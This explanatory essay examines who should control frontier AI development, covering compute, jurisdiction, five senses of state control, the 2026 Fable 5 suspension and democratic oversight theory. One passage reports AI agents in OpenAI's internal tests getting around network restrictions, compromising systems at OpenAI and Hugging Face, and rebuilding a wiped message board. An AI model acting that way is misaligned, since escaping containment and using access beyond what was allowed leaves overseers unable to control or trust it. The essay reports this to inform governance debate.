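# National legal control of general-purpose AI in a democracy

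## Who develops general-purpose AI and who could control it

General-purpose AI is software that can do many kinds of task, such as drafting a contract, writing a computer program or summarising medical papers. ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini are familiar examples. Most earlier AI systems did one thing, such as playing chess or sorting post. General-purpose models at or near the highest capability reached so far are called frontier models, and only a handful of organisations can make them.

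Nearly all of those organisations are private companies. Their models are useful to hospitals and law firms, but also to armies, spies and criminals, so people have begun to ask who should have the final say over how AI is developed. One answer is national legal control, which means that a state's law can set, check and enforce the terms on which anyone develops AI. A government can act on buildings, machines, companies and people inside its borders, but it has much more difficulty controlling a model file that someone has already copied abroad.

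### How a frontier model comes about

Developers need compute, the chips and data centres used to train and run AI models. TSMC manufactures almost every leading AI chip, according to Stanford HAI's *Research and Development* (2026), a chapter of its yearly AI Index. It makes them mainly in Taiwan, though a plant in the United States began work in 2025. The research group Epoch AI estimates in *Geopolitics of AI*, a regularly updated page, that 72% of the AI compute added since 2022 is in the United States and about 10% is in China, including chips made in China.

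The hardware that runs general-purpose AI is housed in very large data centers. Epoch AI's *Largest AI data centers ranked by power capacity, 2026* (2026) estimates that in November 2026 the hardware alone could draw about 1,037 megawatts at a site in New Carlisle, Indiana, where Amazon houses computing for Anthropic, and about 824 at OpenAI's site in Abilene, Texas. The city of San Diego uses about 800 megawatts on average. Buildings of that size are hard to hide, and Epoch estimates the power of some of them from the cooling equipment visible in satellite images.

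The companies that make the models often do not own the chips they use. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) reports that OpenAI and Anthropic own very little of their hardware and rent the rest from Microsoft, Amazon, Google, Oracle and others. Five firms (Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle) held 71% of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025, according to Epoch AI. The chips are also not always in the same country as the firm that uses them. Chinese developers have for some time rented capacity in data centres elsewhere in Asia, a route that the US Department of Commerce has recently narrowed, according to Tom's Hardware's *Beijing's AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind*. A single training run may therefore involve a developer in one country, a chip owner in a second and a data centre in a third, each with its own courts.

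The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, a survey by more than 100 independent experts, sets out in order the stages of development that follow once a developer has compute. Developers and data workers first collect an immense number of examples from across the internet, then clean and filter them. Before there is any model, there are only copies of text and images on servers and people labelling them, some under contract in other countries.

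Next, in pre-training, the developer feeds the examples through a neural network, which is made of layers of simple, connected processing nodes. The strength of each connection is a number called a weight. Whenever the network makes a mistake, the training algorithm adjusts the weights slightly so that the network does better. This takes weeks or months on tens or hundreds of thousands of chips. The result is a long list of weights. The last counts that developers published were near a trillion, according to Stanford HAI, and the frontier companies have since stopped publishing them. At two bytes each, a trillion weights take up about two terabytes, which fits on an ordinary consumer hard drive.

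The physical scale of an AI project shrinks after training, which matters a good deal for any plan to control it. Before and during training, the project is a building that needs as much electricity as a city. Afterwards, the model is a file, and anyone who copies its weights can run it without repeating the training, using far fewer chips than training required.

In post-training, the developer turns the file into a finished model by training it further on chosen examples and by rewarding good outputs and penalising bad ones. Qian, in *Why the US May Never Feel Comfortable Pacing*, cites an estimate by the research firm SemiAnalysis that post-training took about 5% of OpenAI's and Anthropic's combined compute in early 2024 and would take 55% by late 2026, while the share of pre-training fell from 67% to 7%. If that is roughly right, a rule that applied only to one huge initial training run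 would miss most of what now makes a model capable. The developer then joins the model to other software, such as a chat window, filters and web search, to make a system that people can use.

The first users of a new model are usually the developer's own staff. During this stage, called internal deployment, the weights stay on the same servers and nobody outside the company needs to know that the model exists. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, one of the main gaps in public knowledge is how companies build and test their most advanced models. Outsiders, including policymakers, understand little about this, and least about the models that only employees use.

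Developers release models in either closed or open-weight form. With a closed model, customers send requests over the internet to servers that hold the weights, and the developer can restrict the service to chosen customers or switch it off. With an open-weight model, anyone can download the weights. Copies then exist on machines in many countries, and neither the developer nor any government can recall them. A closed model's capabilities can also spread to some extent, because a competitor can train its own model on a stronger model's answers, a technique called distillation. After release, the developer monitors how people use the system, corrects faults and updates it, often through further post-training.

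### Who builds them, and under whose law

Companies produced over 90% of the notable AI models of 2025, by Stanford HAI's count, and the United States produced about five for every three from China. *Why China's AI bench is harder to beat than any single lab* (Gul, 2026) describes the frontier as largely a contest among Anthropic, OpenAI and Google, with xAI, Meta, Amazon and Nvidia also making models. China has dozens of developers with varied origins. DeepSeek grew out of a hedge fund, Z.ai grew out of Tsinghua University, and Meituan, which trained its LongCat 2.0 entirely on Chinese chips, is a food-delivery company.

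Chinese developers trail American ones by months rather than years, though the size of the gap depends on the measure. On Epoch AI's index, which combines many tests, every frontier model from 2023 to the end of 2025 came from the United States, and Chinese models trailed by seven months on average and never by less than four. In late November 2026, Tom's Hardware reported that the leading public model, Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2, scored 65 on another composite index, while the best Chinese model, Kimi K3.1 Pro, scored 47. Mint's *DeepSeek narrows AI gap with US rivals to just 3%* reported a smaller gap in October, citing a Bloomberg Intelligence analysis that gave DeepSeek 81.1 points and Anthropic 83.4 on the LiveBench benchmark. The composite indices are the better guide here because the LiveBench comparison predates Fable 5.2 and rests on a single benchmark, and a few points near the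 top of a scale can represent months of work.

Anthropic, OpenAI and Google all have their headquarters in California, so American law applies to the companies, most of their senior people and most of their chips. This includes state law, and California, New York and Illinois have each passed statutes on frontier safety. Other countries also have some legal power over these companies. Epoch AI lists Google DeepMind, Google's AI laboratory, as both American and British, and the European Union's AI Act applies to models that American companies sell there. Chinese developers are subject to the Chinese government, which mostly leaves them in private hands and directs them through measures such as model registration, data rules and the allocation of compute. The Cairo Review's *Will Washington and Beijing Nationalize AI Labs?* calls this "state steering".

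Other countries buy access to frontier models from foreign companies. France has a serious developer, Mistral, but its Medium 3 model, released in May 2025, scored about 135 on Epoch's index, while OpenAI's o3, released the month before, scored about 147. No French or Canadian company currently trains frontier models, so a minister in either country who wants to decide how they are trained has no domestic developer to regulate.

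### The thesis and its three parts

The thesis is that advanced AI should be developed at home, under the legal authority of a government that answers to its citizens. This does not require public ownership, since a private company could do all the work if the law could bind it. The thesis combines three claims: the work should happen domestically, the law should be able to bind the people who do it, and those who make the law should answer to citizens. A person can accept any one of these claims and reject the other two.

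Some people want their own country to have the data centres and the technical lead but think that binding rules, whoever writes them, would only slow the companies down. They support domestic development without legal control. American federal policy in mid-2026 was close to this position. According to the Cairo Review, the June executive order rejected any licensing of frontier models and offered developers a voluntary way to give the government access up to 30 days before release. Although development was domestic and the government was elected, the order gave the government no legal power to refuse a release.

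A European regulator might take the opposite view, that enforceable law matters most and the location of training hardly matters. Someone could hold that view and also want the rules controlled by independent experts whom voters cannot remove. China has a domestic industry and strong state authority, but no elections through which citizens could replace the people who hold that authority. A citizen of a small democracy might care most about being able to vote on the terms, and be content for an alliance to build the AI abroad under treaties that let her parliament refuse.

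Someone who defends the whole thesis needs a separate reason for each part and must also explain why the parts belong together. For example, evidence that a state can inspect a data centre more easily on its own soil supports the domestic claim but not the other two. A good argument that elected governments should outrank company boards does not show that the servers must be inside the border.

A proposal described as democratic can also give government little power. OpenAI's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) says that democratic governments, "not private companies acting alone", must ultimately determine the rules. Under its proposal, a federal body, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, would test the most capable models before public release. It could recommend changes but could not approve or block a release. Developers would make that decision, and they could go ahead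 without penalty if the testers missed their deadline. Whether this counts as legal authority over development, or only over paperwork about development, depends on how control is defined.

### The rival answers

National control competes with three other answers to the question of who should be in charge:

- **Companies under ordinary law.** Private developers decide what to build and release, subject to the same rules on contracts, liability and crime as any other business.
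- **National control.** A state sets binding terms for the developers within its reach, whether through regulation, licences or ownership.
- **A joint international project.** Several states pool their chips and researchers in one institution, for which CERN, the European physics laboratory, is the usual model.
- **A halt.** States agree to stop frontier development, and to enforce the stop, until researchers can show that it is safe to go on.

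Barnett and Scher (2025), in *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction*, set out a partly similar range of options for the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a nonprofit that regards the present course of AI as likely to end in human extinction. They favour a halt, and mention a CERN-like project only as something that might follow it. They also describe a world in which great powers hold AI back by threatening to sabotage each other's projects, though this is more a prediction about how rivals might behave than a view about who should have authority. They rate their "US National Project" as having a high risk of losing control of the AI, of war and of lasting authoritarian rule, and a low risk only of misuse by outsiders. But this project is a government race to build AI far beyond human ability and to dominate other states with it. National legal control is a much wider category that includes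 a government that licenses its companies and makes them wait, and the ratings do not apply to that case without further argument.

The four answers can also follow one another. Barnett and Scher doubt that light regulation can last, and expect governments to step in as AI gains military and economic weight. A halt would require states that can stop companies on their own territory, so even people who want development to end need some national legal control.

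### Why the question became pressing in 2026

Until recently this debate took place mostly among AI safety researchers and in classified policy discussions. According to the Cairo Review, it became public in early 2026 with the dispute between the Pentagon and Anthropic over military uses of the company's models. By then defence and intelligence agencies wanted frontier models inside their own secure systems, and a supplier's terms of use had become a government concern.

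Anthropic judged one of its models, Mythos, too good at finding software weaknesses to be released generally, and gave it only to selected organisations. The Cairo Review takes this as conceding the central premise of state control, that some capabilities are too consequential for an ordinary product launch. That goes too far, because Anthropic conceded only that somebody should restrict access, and for a time it did so itself. Still, when a company decides which banks and software makers may have a powerful tool, it is hard to avoid asking who gave it that authority.

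The speed of AI development added to the pressure. In June, OpenAI described early signs of recursive self-improvement, in which AI accelerates the development of further AI, and admitted that policymakers had no reliable way to measure it. If a legislature needs two years to pass a statute, the models it covers may be out of use by then.

Later in June, the US government used its export powers to make Anthropic withdraw its two most advanced models for some weeks. No settled procedure existed for such a decision, so officials from several agencies, Anthropic and, according to press accounts, its cloud provider Amazon worked one out as they went along. None of this involved the state taking ownership. The open questions were who may hold the weights, who may release a model and to whom, and whose decision stands when the company and the government disagree.

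## What it means for a state to control AI development

People who say that a government controls AI may mean that its law applies to the developers, that it owns them, that it gives them orders, that it can stop them, or that it can see what they are doing and act in time. A state can have any one of these kinds of control without the other four. Someone can argue for one kind and then demand another, so it helps to distinguish all five before weighing the case for national control.

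### Five relations that "control" can name

A state has jurisdiction over a developer when its law applies to what the developer does. *How Sovereign Is Sovereign Compute?* (Richardson, Yi and colleagues, 2025) describes two grounds for jurisdiction that matter for data centres. Under the territorial principle, a state may regulate conduct on its own soil or with substantial effects there. Under the nationality principle, it may regulate its own citizens and companies wherever they act. An American company's data centre in Poland is therefore subject to both Polish and American law. But jurisdiction alone gives a government very little control. A country could have jurisdiction over a foreign company's data centre on its territory, yet have no statute on AI, no power to halt a training run and no inspector who would recognise one.

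Ownership means holding shares in the developer or its assets. A sovereign wealth fund with non-voting shares in a foreign laboratory would receive dividends, but it could not instruct the staff or block a release, and its government's law would not apply to the laboratory. The fund would probably learn about new models at the same time as the public.

Command is the power to tell a developer what to do, such as to train a model to break codes or to serve the army before other customers. A defence ministry can gain this power over a foreign laboratory by contract. The ministry can then direct the project team and cancel its own order, but it cannot stop the laboratory from training or releasing a similar model for someone else, and it sees only what the team sends.

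A veto is the authority to stop a training run or a release. Suppose an alliance's treaty lets each member block the release of a jointly funded model, and the laboratory is in one member state, under that state's law and ownership. A small country elsewhere in the alliance can block the release even though it cannot give the researchers instructions and knows only what the host government tells it about the model.

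Operational capacity is the practical ability to see what is happening in AI development and act in time, with or without the right to do so. For example, an intelligence service that has secretly broken into a foreign laboratory's network may be able to follow a training run hour by hour and corrupt it, even though it has no legal authority over the laboratory, does not own it and cannot give its staff orders.

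A government may be able to examine a model before its launch without being able to stop the launch. Britain's AI Security Institute helped test Claude Fable 5's safeguards before Anthropic launched the model, according to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026). British officials had no power over the launch.

### A veto in use

On 12 June 2026, the US government sent Anthropic a letter ordering it to suspend access to Fable 5 and one other model for every foreign national, inside or outside the United States, including its own foreign employees. To be sure of complying, Anthropic switched both models off for all customers. The order most likely rested on a 2018 export control statute, according to Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic "Export Controls Directive"* (2026). The Commerce Department had often used that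 statute to send private letters to companies selling chips to China, but never for anything so broad. The department published neither the order nor its reasons.

The government did not own Anthropic, and no export control had covered the two models until that day, yet the government could take a product away from hundreds of millions of people in an evening. The order restricted access, but as Anthropic described it, nothing in it forbade the company to train its next model. The order also came after the release, and it worked only because Anthropic had kept the weights on servers that the company could switch off.

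A government that can stop a product can also bargain over its design, so a veto can turn into something close to command. MeriTalk reported that the Commerce Department lifted the controls on 30 June after Anthropic agreed to strengthen its safeguards against cyber misuse and to cooperate more closely with the government. According to Bove (2026), Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick wrote that officials had spent the two weeks working with the company to ensure Fable had "alignment" with American interests. The next developer to receive an informal request will remember this, which may be why the Center for American Progress' *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* (2026) describes the administration's later framework for frontier models as voluntary in name only.

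### Control as the ability to stop something in time

*Who Can Say No?* (Rosenbacke, Rosenbacke and colleagues, 2026) defines control more strictly. Under this definition, control exists when identifiable people can detect a serious problem, challenge the decision behind it, and prevent, interrupt or limit the action while doing so can still change the outcome. The ability to warn, audit or recommend is not enough. Those people must also be accountable if they fail to act when they should.

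Of the five relations, this definition combines a veto with operational capacity, and it adds accountability. It does not mention ownership or command. Nor does it strictly require jurisdiction, because a contract could give an outsider the power to stop a laboratory. Rosenbacke and colleagues propose starting with contracts, although they accept that only a statute would bind an unwilling laboratory.

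Control of an AI system can be technical or institutional. Technical control means that someone is able to monitor, constrain or stop the system. Institutional control means that identifiable people have the information, authority, independence and time to decide whether that should be done. A working shutdown switch provides technical control, but institutional control requires that someone is allowed to use the switch, knows when to use it and will not lose their job for doing so.

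An incident at OpenAI in 2026 shows how both technical and institutional control can fail. Between May and July, AI agents in the company's internal training and security tests got around network restrictions and compromised parts of its systems and those of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. OpenAI wiped a message board that the agents had been using, but they built a new one within days of the tests restarting. Institutional control also failed, because engineers saw some of the unauthorised traffic in May but nobody understood its wider significance until an audit in July. A government agency that relied on the company's reports would have learned of the problem even later.

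Rosenbacke and colleagues also consider a power to stop to be only a claim until someone has used or tested it. Their example is the Swiss financial regulator, which had broad powers over Credit Suisse and had voiced concerns about the bank for years. It used many of its powers but never the strongest, and the bank collapsed over a weekend in 2023.

The June order only partly meets this standard. The US government showed that it had real power by using it. But public reporting collected by The Cairo Review suggests that officials heard of the problem from Amazon's cloud business, which would mean that detection depended on a private company choosing to report it. Anthropic had little chance to challenge the order because it learned of it on the day it had to comply. The company argued that other public models could find the same software flaws, and that the government should be able to block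 unsafe releases only under a transparent process set by statute. Because officials gave no public reasons, outsiders had little basis for judging whether the government had acted well.

The accountability condition is the most debatable part of the definition. A secret agency that could halt any laboratory at will, and answered to nobody, would control AI in the ordinary sense of the word, but the definition implies that it would not. The condition has a practical reason, since an official who loses nothing by doing nothing may never use the power. Still, it is clearer to describe what a state can do and to ask separately whether its citizens control the state.

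### Legal and operational sovereignty

Cruzes (2026), in *AI Infrastructure Sovereignty*, makes a similar distinction for data centres and networks. Legal sovereignty covers jurisdiction, compliance and formal ownership. Operational sovereignty is the ability to observe the system, make and check decisions about it, and carry them out within local rules and physical limits. A ministry that owns a data centre outright has legal sovereignty over it, but very little operational sovereignty if a foreign supplier's software monitors the machines and controls which jobs they run. Cruzes treats sovereignty as a matter of degree that depends on which parts of the system a country runs itself and which dependencies it knowingly accepts.

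The two distinctions overlap but are not the same. Cruzes, an optical network engineer, describes what is needed to keep AI running, while Rosenbacke and colleagues are concerned with the ability to stop it. Institutional control requires more than legal sovereignty, because a regulator with full legal authority may still lack information or time. Operational sovereignty concerns electricity, cooling, networks and the software that runs them. A government could manage all of these and still not know what a model in training will be able to do.

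The gap between legal and practical control is common. Richardson and colleagues collected 775 existing and planned data centre projects outside the United States and tried to identify each one's operator. American companies operated 18% of the projects but 48% of the total by investment value, and 56% by value among projects reported to involve AI. Domestic companies operated only 11% of the total by value. These figures are rough because the data end in 2024, investment is used as a proxy for computing capacity, and the researchers could not identify an operator for 36% of the value. They are still enough to show that a country can have a data centre within its borders that none of its own companies operates.

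### Soft nationalisation

Nationalisation is the transfer of a company to state ownership. Soft nationalisation is growing state control over companies that stay privately owned. The idea dates from 2024 and describes a gradual scale of control, whereas people who expected the American government to step in at that time often imagined a single secret project like the wartime Manhattan Project. At the mild end, developers must report large training runs and test results. Further along, the government places inspectors permanently inside the laboratories, licenses each large training run, approves important customers or requires security clearances for researchers. It may then appoint directors and decide who gets chips. The scale ends in full nationalisation, when the government buys or seizes the company.

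The Cairo Review predicts that the United States will increase its control of AI development in three stages. The government would first monitor laboratories through reporting and evaluation. It would then require its permission for some training runs and releases. Finally, it would integrate laboratories into its own operations, with classified projects and priority access to chips and power. Seizing laboratories outright would become a serious option only if the government found these measures inadequate or a crisis occurred.

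The concept rests on the claim that ownership and control are separable. A government worried about national security usually wants specific things, such as keeping a model away from a rival state or having it available for defence. It can pursue each of them with a legal power made for that purpose and leave the company's ordinary products alone. *The End of the Foundation Model Era* (2026) similarly argues that governments have taken authority over the strategic uses of powerful technologies rather than the underlying science. A "golden share" gives a government a veto over a company's major decisions with almost no ownership. The small non-voting stakes in AI companies that Kalash (2026) suggests in *Is the Age of Purely Private-Sector AI Coming to an End?* would instead give a government some ownership without control.

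One weakness of the concept is its breadth. Banks and drug makers report to regulators and need permission for much of what they do, but hardly anyone says that the state has nationalised them. Using the same term for a reporting duty and a government-appointed board can make it hard to tell ordinary regulation from a takeover.

A single scale is also misleading because the measures differ in kind. Reporting adds to a government's operational capacity, a licence gives it a veto, and a priority order gives it command. A government can have extensive power of one kind and none of another. In June 2026, for example, the United States exercised a veto by forcing the withdrawal of two models, while its early access to new ones was still formally voluntary.

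The forecast that governments will stop short of ownership could also be wrong. If political leaders came to believe that a laboratory was about to build AI far beyond human ability, they might consider the cost and legal difficulty of a takeover minor. Soft nationalisation would then be a phase before full state ownership, though ownership and control would still be different things.

### Four cases

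The table applies the five relations to four invented cases, from the point of view of one national government.

| Case | Does its law apply? | Does it own the developer? | Can it give orders? | Can it stop training or release? | Can it see and act in time? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A state-owned laboratory that nobody inspects | Yes | Yes | Yes | On paper | No |
| A private laboratory that has obeyed a stop order | Yes | No | No | Yes | At least once |
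| A foreign model served from domestic data centres | To the servers, not to the training | No | No | Local service only | Only with the operator's help |
| Openly published weights | To users at home | No | No | Only before publication | It can study the model but not recall it |

Although the state-owned laboratory has the most entries in its favour, it may be the least safe of the four. The minister can appoint its director and order any run to stop, but will not know that a run needs stopping if no official reads the logs or tests the models. The state owns none of the private laboratory, yet it comes closer to controlling it, as Rosenbacke and colleagues define control. How close it comes depends on whether officials found the problem themselves or happened to be told about it.

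The government can order the local data centre to disconnect the foreign model, but it has no influence over how the developer trains the next version and cannot keep the service running if the developer or the developer's government withdraws it. The June order applied to foreign nationals wherever they were, so a European customer would have lost access even if the servers had been in Europe. According to Fortune (2026), the cut-off made Europeans feel their dependence on American technology, and a proposed European law aims to triple the EU's data centre capacity in five to seven years. More data centres would give European governments more jurisdiction, but whether those governments would also gain practical control depends on who operates the centres and whose models they run.

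Once a developer has published a model's weights, no government can control who uses it by placing a supervisor inside the company or vetoing its release. A government can still punish people at home who misuse the model. Other governments may welcome open weights, because no foreign supplier can switch off a model that they run on their own machines. The Cairo Review expects disputes like the one over Fable 5 to make Chinese open-weight models more attractive abroad for this reason.

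### Which kind of control each argument needs

If elected governments are to outrank company boards, they need jurisdiction and a veto, because without these powers the board has the last word. They also need enough operational capacity to judge what they are approving. They do not need to own anything or direct the research.

If the reason for state control is the danger that a model will help someone make a weapon or escape its developer's control, the government needs the same powers early enough to find the problem and act before the weights leave the company. Ackerman (2026), in *We Need to Nationalize the AI Companies*, calls AI a weapon of mass destruction that oligarchs should not hold, and concludes that the state should take over the companies. The comparison with weapons supports giving the state power to inspect and stop development, but a change of owner provides neither power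 by itself. The objection to oligarchs supports public ownership more directly, because it concerns who holds the wealth and power. If the aim is only to share the profits, non-voting shares would be enough.

The national security argument usually needs something else again, which is assured use. In the dispute between the Pentagon and Anthropic, the company would not allow its models to be used for mass surveillance of Americans or for fully autonomous weapons. Wei and Shu (2026), in *Preserving Decision Sovereignty in Military AI*, list several ways in which a supplier can shape what an army does without any formal command over it. The supplier can build refusals into the model, change the model in an update or withdraw the service, and the army may be unable to find out why the model refused a request. They say that a state keeps its authority only if it controls six things:

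- which outputs may inform which actions
- which model handles each task
- which version runs, and when it changes
- the limits on use
- the records
- the final approval of any action

The paper's remedy is for the state to own the surrounding system and treat each company's model as a replaceable part. If that works, an army can secure its own decisions without controlling how companies develop AI, and the national security argument for national control is weaker than it first seems. However, the paper offers no experiment and promotes a design whose inner workings its authors keep secret. Replacement is also harder when only a few companies make frontier models, because the substitute may be months behind or come with similar restrictions.

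A country worried about depending on foreign AI may want secure access to it, or a say in how developers train it. For secure access, the country needs the chips, power and staff to run the models, and a copy of the weights, for which open weights from abroad might be enough. To have a say in training, it needs jurisdiction over the developers, or a treaty with a government that has it.

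## What makes state control democratic

A government can have every kind of control over AI development without its citizens having any. If a general seized power in a country with large data centres, he could command the developers there and stop their work, but its people would have no more say than before. Elections give citizens much more control, but a vote every few years is a blunt way to influence a decision about a single model, which officials may make within days and in secret.

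Debates about AI sovereignty, meaning a state's ability to govern and use AI without needing foreign consent, often overlook the difference between a state's power and its citizens' power. *Who Can Change Course?* (Tran, 2026) reviews this literature and cites a study by Mügge, which found that the European Union's debate has generally given more weight to legal independence and competitiveness than to the power of citizens. A European ministry that drops an American supplier may gain freedom of action without giving citizens any more power.

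### Influence that gives government a direction

In his account of popular control in *On the People's Terms*, the Irish philosopher Philip Pettit treats control as influence that imposes a direction. An ordinary man who stands in a crossroads waving his arms influences the traffic but only causes chaos. A police officer who makes the same gestures controls the traffic, because drivers go where she points. Voters who merely make a government nervous are like the man, in that they influence the government without controlling it.

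In the chapter *Democratic control*, Pettit (2012) requires the people's influence to be individualised (each citizen has an equal share in it), unconditioned (it does not depend on anyone's goodwill) and efficacious (it changes what the government does). It must also push the government in a direction acceptable to those who are willing to live with others as equals. A company that surveyed its users about a new model and followed the results exactly would give them influence, but that influence would not be unconditioned, because the company could stop listening whenever it liked.

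*The what, the why and the how of democracy* (Pettit, 2025) offers a simpler test. People who dislike a government decision should have reason to believe that it was tough luck, and not the work of a hostile or indifferent will. Suppose a parliament debates a model in public and refuses to license it. A business owner who needed the model will be annoyed, but she has heard the reasons and may win the next vote. The customers who lost access to Claude Fable 5 in June 2026 had much less reason to believe this, because the government did not publicly explain its order. An elected administration issued that order, which shows that a government can win elections and still fail the test.

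Ingham (2015), in *Theorems and Models in Political Theory*, found a gap between Pettit's ideal and the institutions that Pettit expects to deliver it. The ideal is that government follows a direction every citizen is actually disposed to accept. The institutions ensure only that the government breaks none of the norms that everybody accepts. In Ingham's example, there are two citizens and three possible policies, x, y and z. The government likes z best, then x, then y. Both citizens accept a norm that rules out z, and the second citizen also accepts a norm that rules out everything except y. The government must respect only the norm they share, so it chooses x, even though x violates the second citizen's other norm.

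The second citizen then replaces both of her norms with one that permits only x, so she now wants exactly what the government is doing. But the two citizens no longer share a norm that forbids z, so the government switches to z, which both of them reject. Ingham proves that Pettit's model always allows perverse results of this kind unless one citizen's norms alone determine the policy.

AI policy could easily produce such a case. One voter may oppose a model's release because it could help someone build a weapon, and another because she could lose her job to it. A government that had to respect only the reasons they shared could release the model against the wishes of both. Pettit's conditions are still useful for finding where citizens lack power, but meeting them does not guarantee a policy that anyone wants.

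### Delegating a decision and surrendering it

Citizens cannot follow every test of every model, so other people must make most decisions for them. The American political scientist Robert Dahl asked when this is compatible with democracy. In *Las armas nucleares* (Dahl 1985), a lecture drawn from his book *Controlling Nuclear Weapons: Democracy versus Guardianship*, he attacks what he called guardianship, or rule by experts whom citizens cannot direct or replace. Plato wrote the classic defence of this idea. Guardians would need moral understanding, technical knowledge and the will to put the public good before their own. Dahl tested his argument on nuclear weapons, which he thought offered about the best case for such rulers, since few subjects are as complex and none has larger possible consequences.

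He argued that guardians fail even there. Whether a country may threaten to kill millions of civilians to prevent a war is a moral question, and weapons experts have no special competence in it. Their technical judgement is also less reliable than it looks. When American planners put several warheads on each missile, critics using little more than common sense predicted that the Soviet Union would do the same. It did, which made arms control harder. As late as 1982, the American centre that would have warned of a missile attack had no reliable emergency power supply.

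Dahl argues that expertise does not seem to give people a correct attitude to risk. He uses an example from the psychologists Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky, in which a disease will kill 600 people unless the government acts. One programme would save 200 people for certain. The other has a one-third chance of saving all 600 and a two-thirds chance of saving nobody, so on average it also saves 200. Most people choose the certain programme when they read this description, but choose the gamble when the same options are described in different words. Sophisticated respondents switch as often as naive ones. An AI researcher may be better than a bus driver at estimating the chance that a model will help a terrorist, but she has no special knowledge of how large a chance the country should accept in return for faster medical research.

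Citizens can still delegate decisions to experts. For Dahl, this stops being delegation when citizens no longer know enough to set safe terms for those experts. They have then "alienated" their authority, or given it away. Foreign Policy In Focus' *Nuclear Weapons Are Not Only a Threat to Our Survival but Democracy* quotes him as saying that the outward forms of democracy then "clothe a de facto regime of guardianship". Under full guardianship, the people could take their authority back only by revolution.

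On this view, a decision is still delegated as long as the people who handed it over can understand the terms, check whether the experts are keeping to them, and take the decision back. Many central banks meet these conditions, because a public statute sets the bank's aim, anyone can look up the inflation rate, and parliament can amend the statute. An AI agency with a secret mandate and secret test results would be much closer to a guardian, even if an elected minister had appointed its director.

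Pettit is more willing than Dahl to make some officials independent of politicians. He would not let a governing party draw electoral districts, for example, because it would draw them to suit itself. A summary of his work published by the think tank IEET lists the safeguards he wants for independent bodies, including a clear and limited brief, regular public reports, freedom of information requests and questioning by elected representatives. These safeguards would also help keep a body on the right side of Dahl's line. They are harder to apply to an agency that tests models for dangerous abilities, since a full public report might teach people how to use those abilities.

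### The chain from voters to the model

Political scientists describe representative government as a chain in which each person or body with authority, called the principal, hands decisions to an agent. For AI, the chain has five links, and each principal needs information about its agent and a way to sanction it.

| Principal and agent | What the principal must know | What the principal can do |
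|---|---|---|
| Voters and legislature | How members voted, and roughly what AI developers are doing | Vote members out |
| Legislature and executive | How officials use their powers, including in secret | Change the law, withhold money, hold hearings or impeach; in a parliamentary system, dismiss the government |
| Executive and agency | Whether the agency tests the right models and reports honestly | Replace its leaders or overrule them, where the law allows |
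| Agency and company | What the company is training, what its tests found and who can reach the weights | Impose fines, stop a release or withdraw a licence, if a statute provides for it |
| Company and model | What the model does when nobody is watching | Retrain it, cut off its access or switch it off |

The chain simplifies how any real government works. Americans elect their president separately from Congress, so a president can claim his own mandate when the two disagree. A company is also not the agency's agent in the usual sense, because it began the work with its own money and for its own purposes, and the agency only sets limits on what it does.

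The sanctions work differently at the bottom of the chain. Fear of dismissal may make a minister behave better in advance, but a developer cannot count on the prospect of a shutdown to improve a model's behaviour, so it depends on noticing problems quickly. According to Irreplaceable Education Fund's *Complaint for Injunctive Relief for Violations of the Unfair Competition Law* (2026), OpenAI did not discover its agents' July attack on Hugging Face until days after it happened.

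Information can also get lost on its way up to voters. If each of the five links passed on 80% of problems, voters would hear of only about a third. Real links do not fail independently, but the arithmetic shows why a chain of fairly good supervisors can leave the public badly informed. Knowledge must also reach somebody who can use it, a condition that Tran calls "authoritative corrigibility".

Scholars disagree about how much control a legislature keeps when it delegates. *Learning from Oversight* (Lupia and McCubbins, 1994) describes one camp that expects expert officials to mislead legislators systematically and concludes that delegation amounts to abdication. Another camp points to legislatures' extensive oversight and assumes that it is enough. For AI, the answer depends heavily on what kind of oversight is possible.

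### Inspections and complaints

McCubbins and Schwartz (1984), in *Congressional Oversight Overlooked*, compared two ways the US Congress supervises the executive. In "police patrol" oversight, Congress examines a sample of an agency's work on its own initiative, looking for violations of Congress's goals. In "fire alarm" oversight, it gives citizens and interest groups the means to discover and report violations, then responds to their complaints. McCubbins and Schwartz argued that fire alarms are often the sensible choice, because the people an agency harms have a strong reason to notice and Congress need not spend time inspecting agencies that are behaving well. They were replying to critics who had accused Congress of neglecting oversight because it patrolled so little.

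Secrecy reduces the number of people who can monitor intelligence agencies. War on the Rocks' *When the World's at Stake* reports that often fewer than ten congressional staff can oversee a given intelligence matter, and that committees must negotiate for information with the agencies they supervise. The political scientist Amy Zegart found that Congress's limited expertise and weak power over intelligence budgets were also major causes of poor oversight. More security clearances would not fix either problem.

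Alarms suffer more from secrecy, because the people who would normally raise them do not know that anything has happened. Mary Sturtevant, who worked for the Senate Intelligence Committee, explained in 1992 that few outsiders both had legitimate access to the programmes and wished to bring information to the committee, according to the Federation of American Scientists' *A Candid Look at the Senate Intelligence Committee* (2013). A highway agency hears from drivers and builders, but a secret programme has hardly any equivalent groups. In the mid-1970s, according to Inkstick's *Legislating Peace and Security Part II*, only two congressional staffers had the clearances to look inside the National Security Agency, and they concentrated on its budget. The remaining alarm is often a leak. Congress began asking questions after a 1974 press report alleged that the CIA was illegally spying on Americans.

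Both kinds of oversight can work for AI, but at different stages. Once a model is on sale, millions of users can notice its faults, and journalists and researchers can test it. Before release, when only the developer's staff use it, alarms depend on employees who are willing to speak, so patrols matter more. Some of the most serious dangers arise at this earlier stage, when a thief could steal the weights or a model could escape its restrictions. Government secrecy adds to the problem. For instance, outsiders cannot complain that officials have broken the terms of the federal framework for reviewing frontier models if the administration keeps those terms secret.

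### Atomic energy as a test

The United States has put a technology of this importance under complete state control once before. During the Second World War, the Manhattan Project spent about two billion dollars building an atomic bomb. The government hid the money in the army's budget, and most members of Congress voted for it without knowing what it was for. In 1944, Secretary of War Henry Stimson told a handful of congressional leaders about the project so that they could get the funds approved without a debate.

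As a senator, Harry Truman led a committee that investigated waste in war production, and through that work he nearly discovered the atomic bomb project. In 1943 he asked about a huge plant in Washington State, which was being built to make plutonium, but he dropped the matter when Secretary of War Henry Stimson asked him to. After almost three months as vice president, he still knew little more than that a large secret project existed. He received his first full briefing on 25 April 1945, nearly two weeks after becoming president and less than four months before the bombing of Hiroshima.

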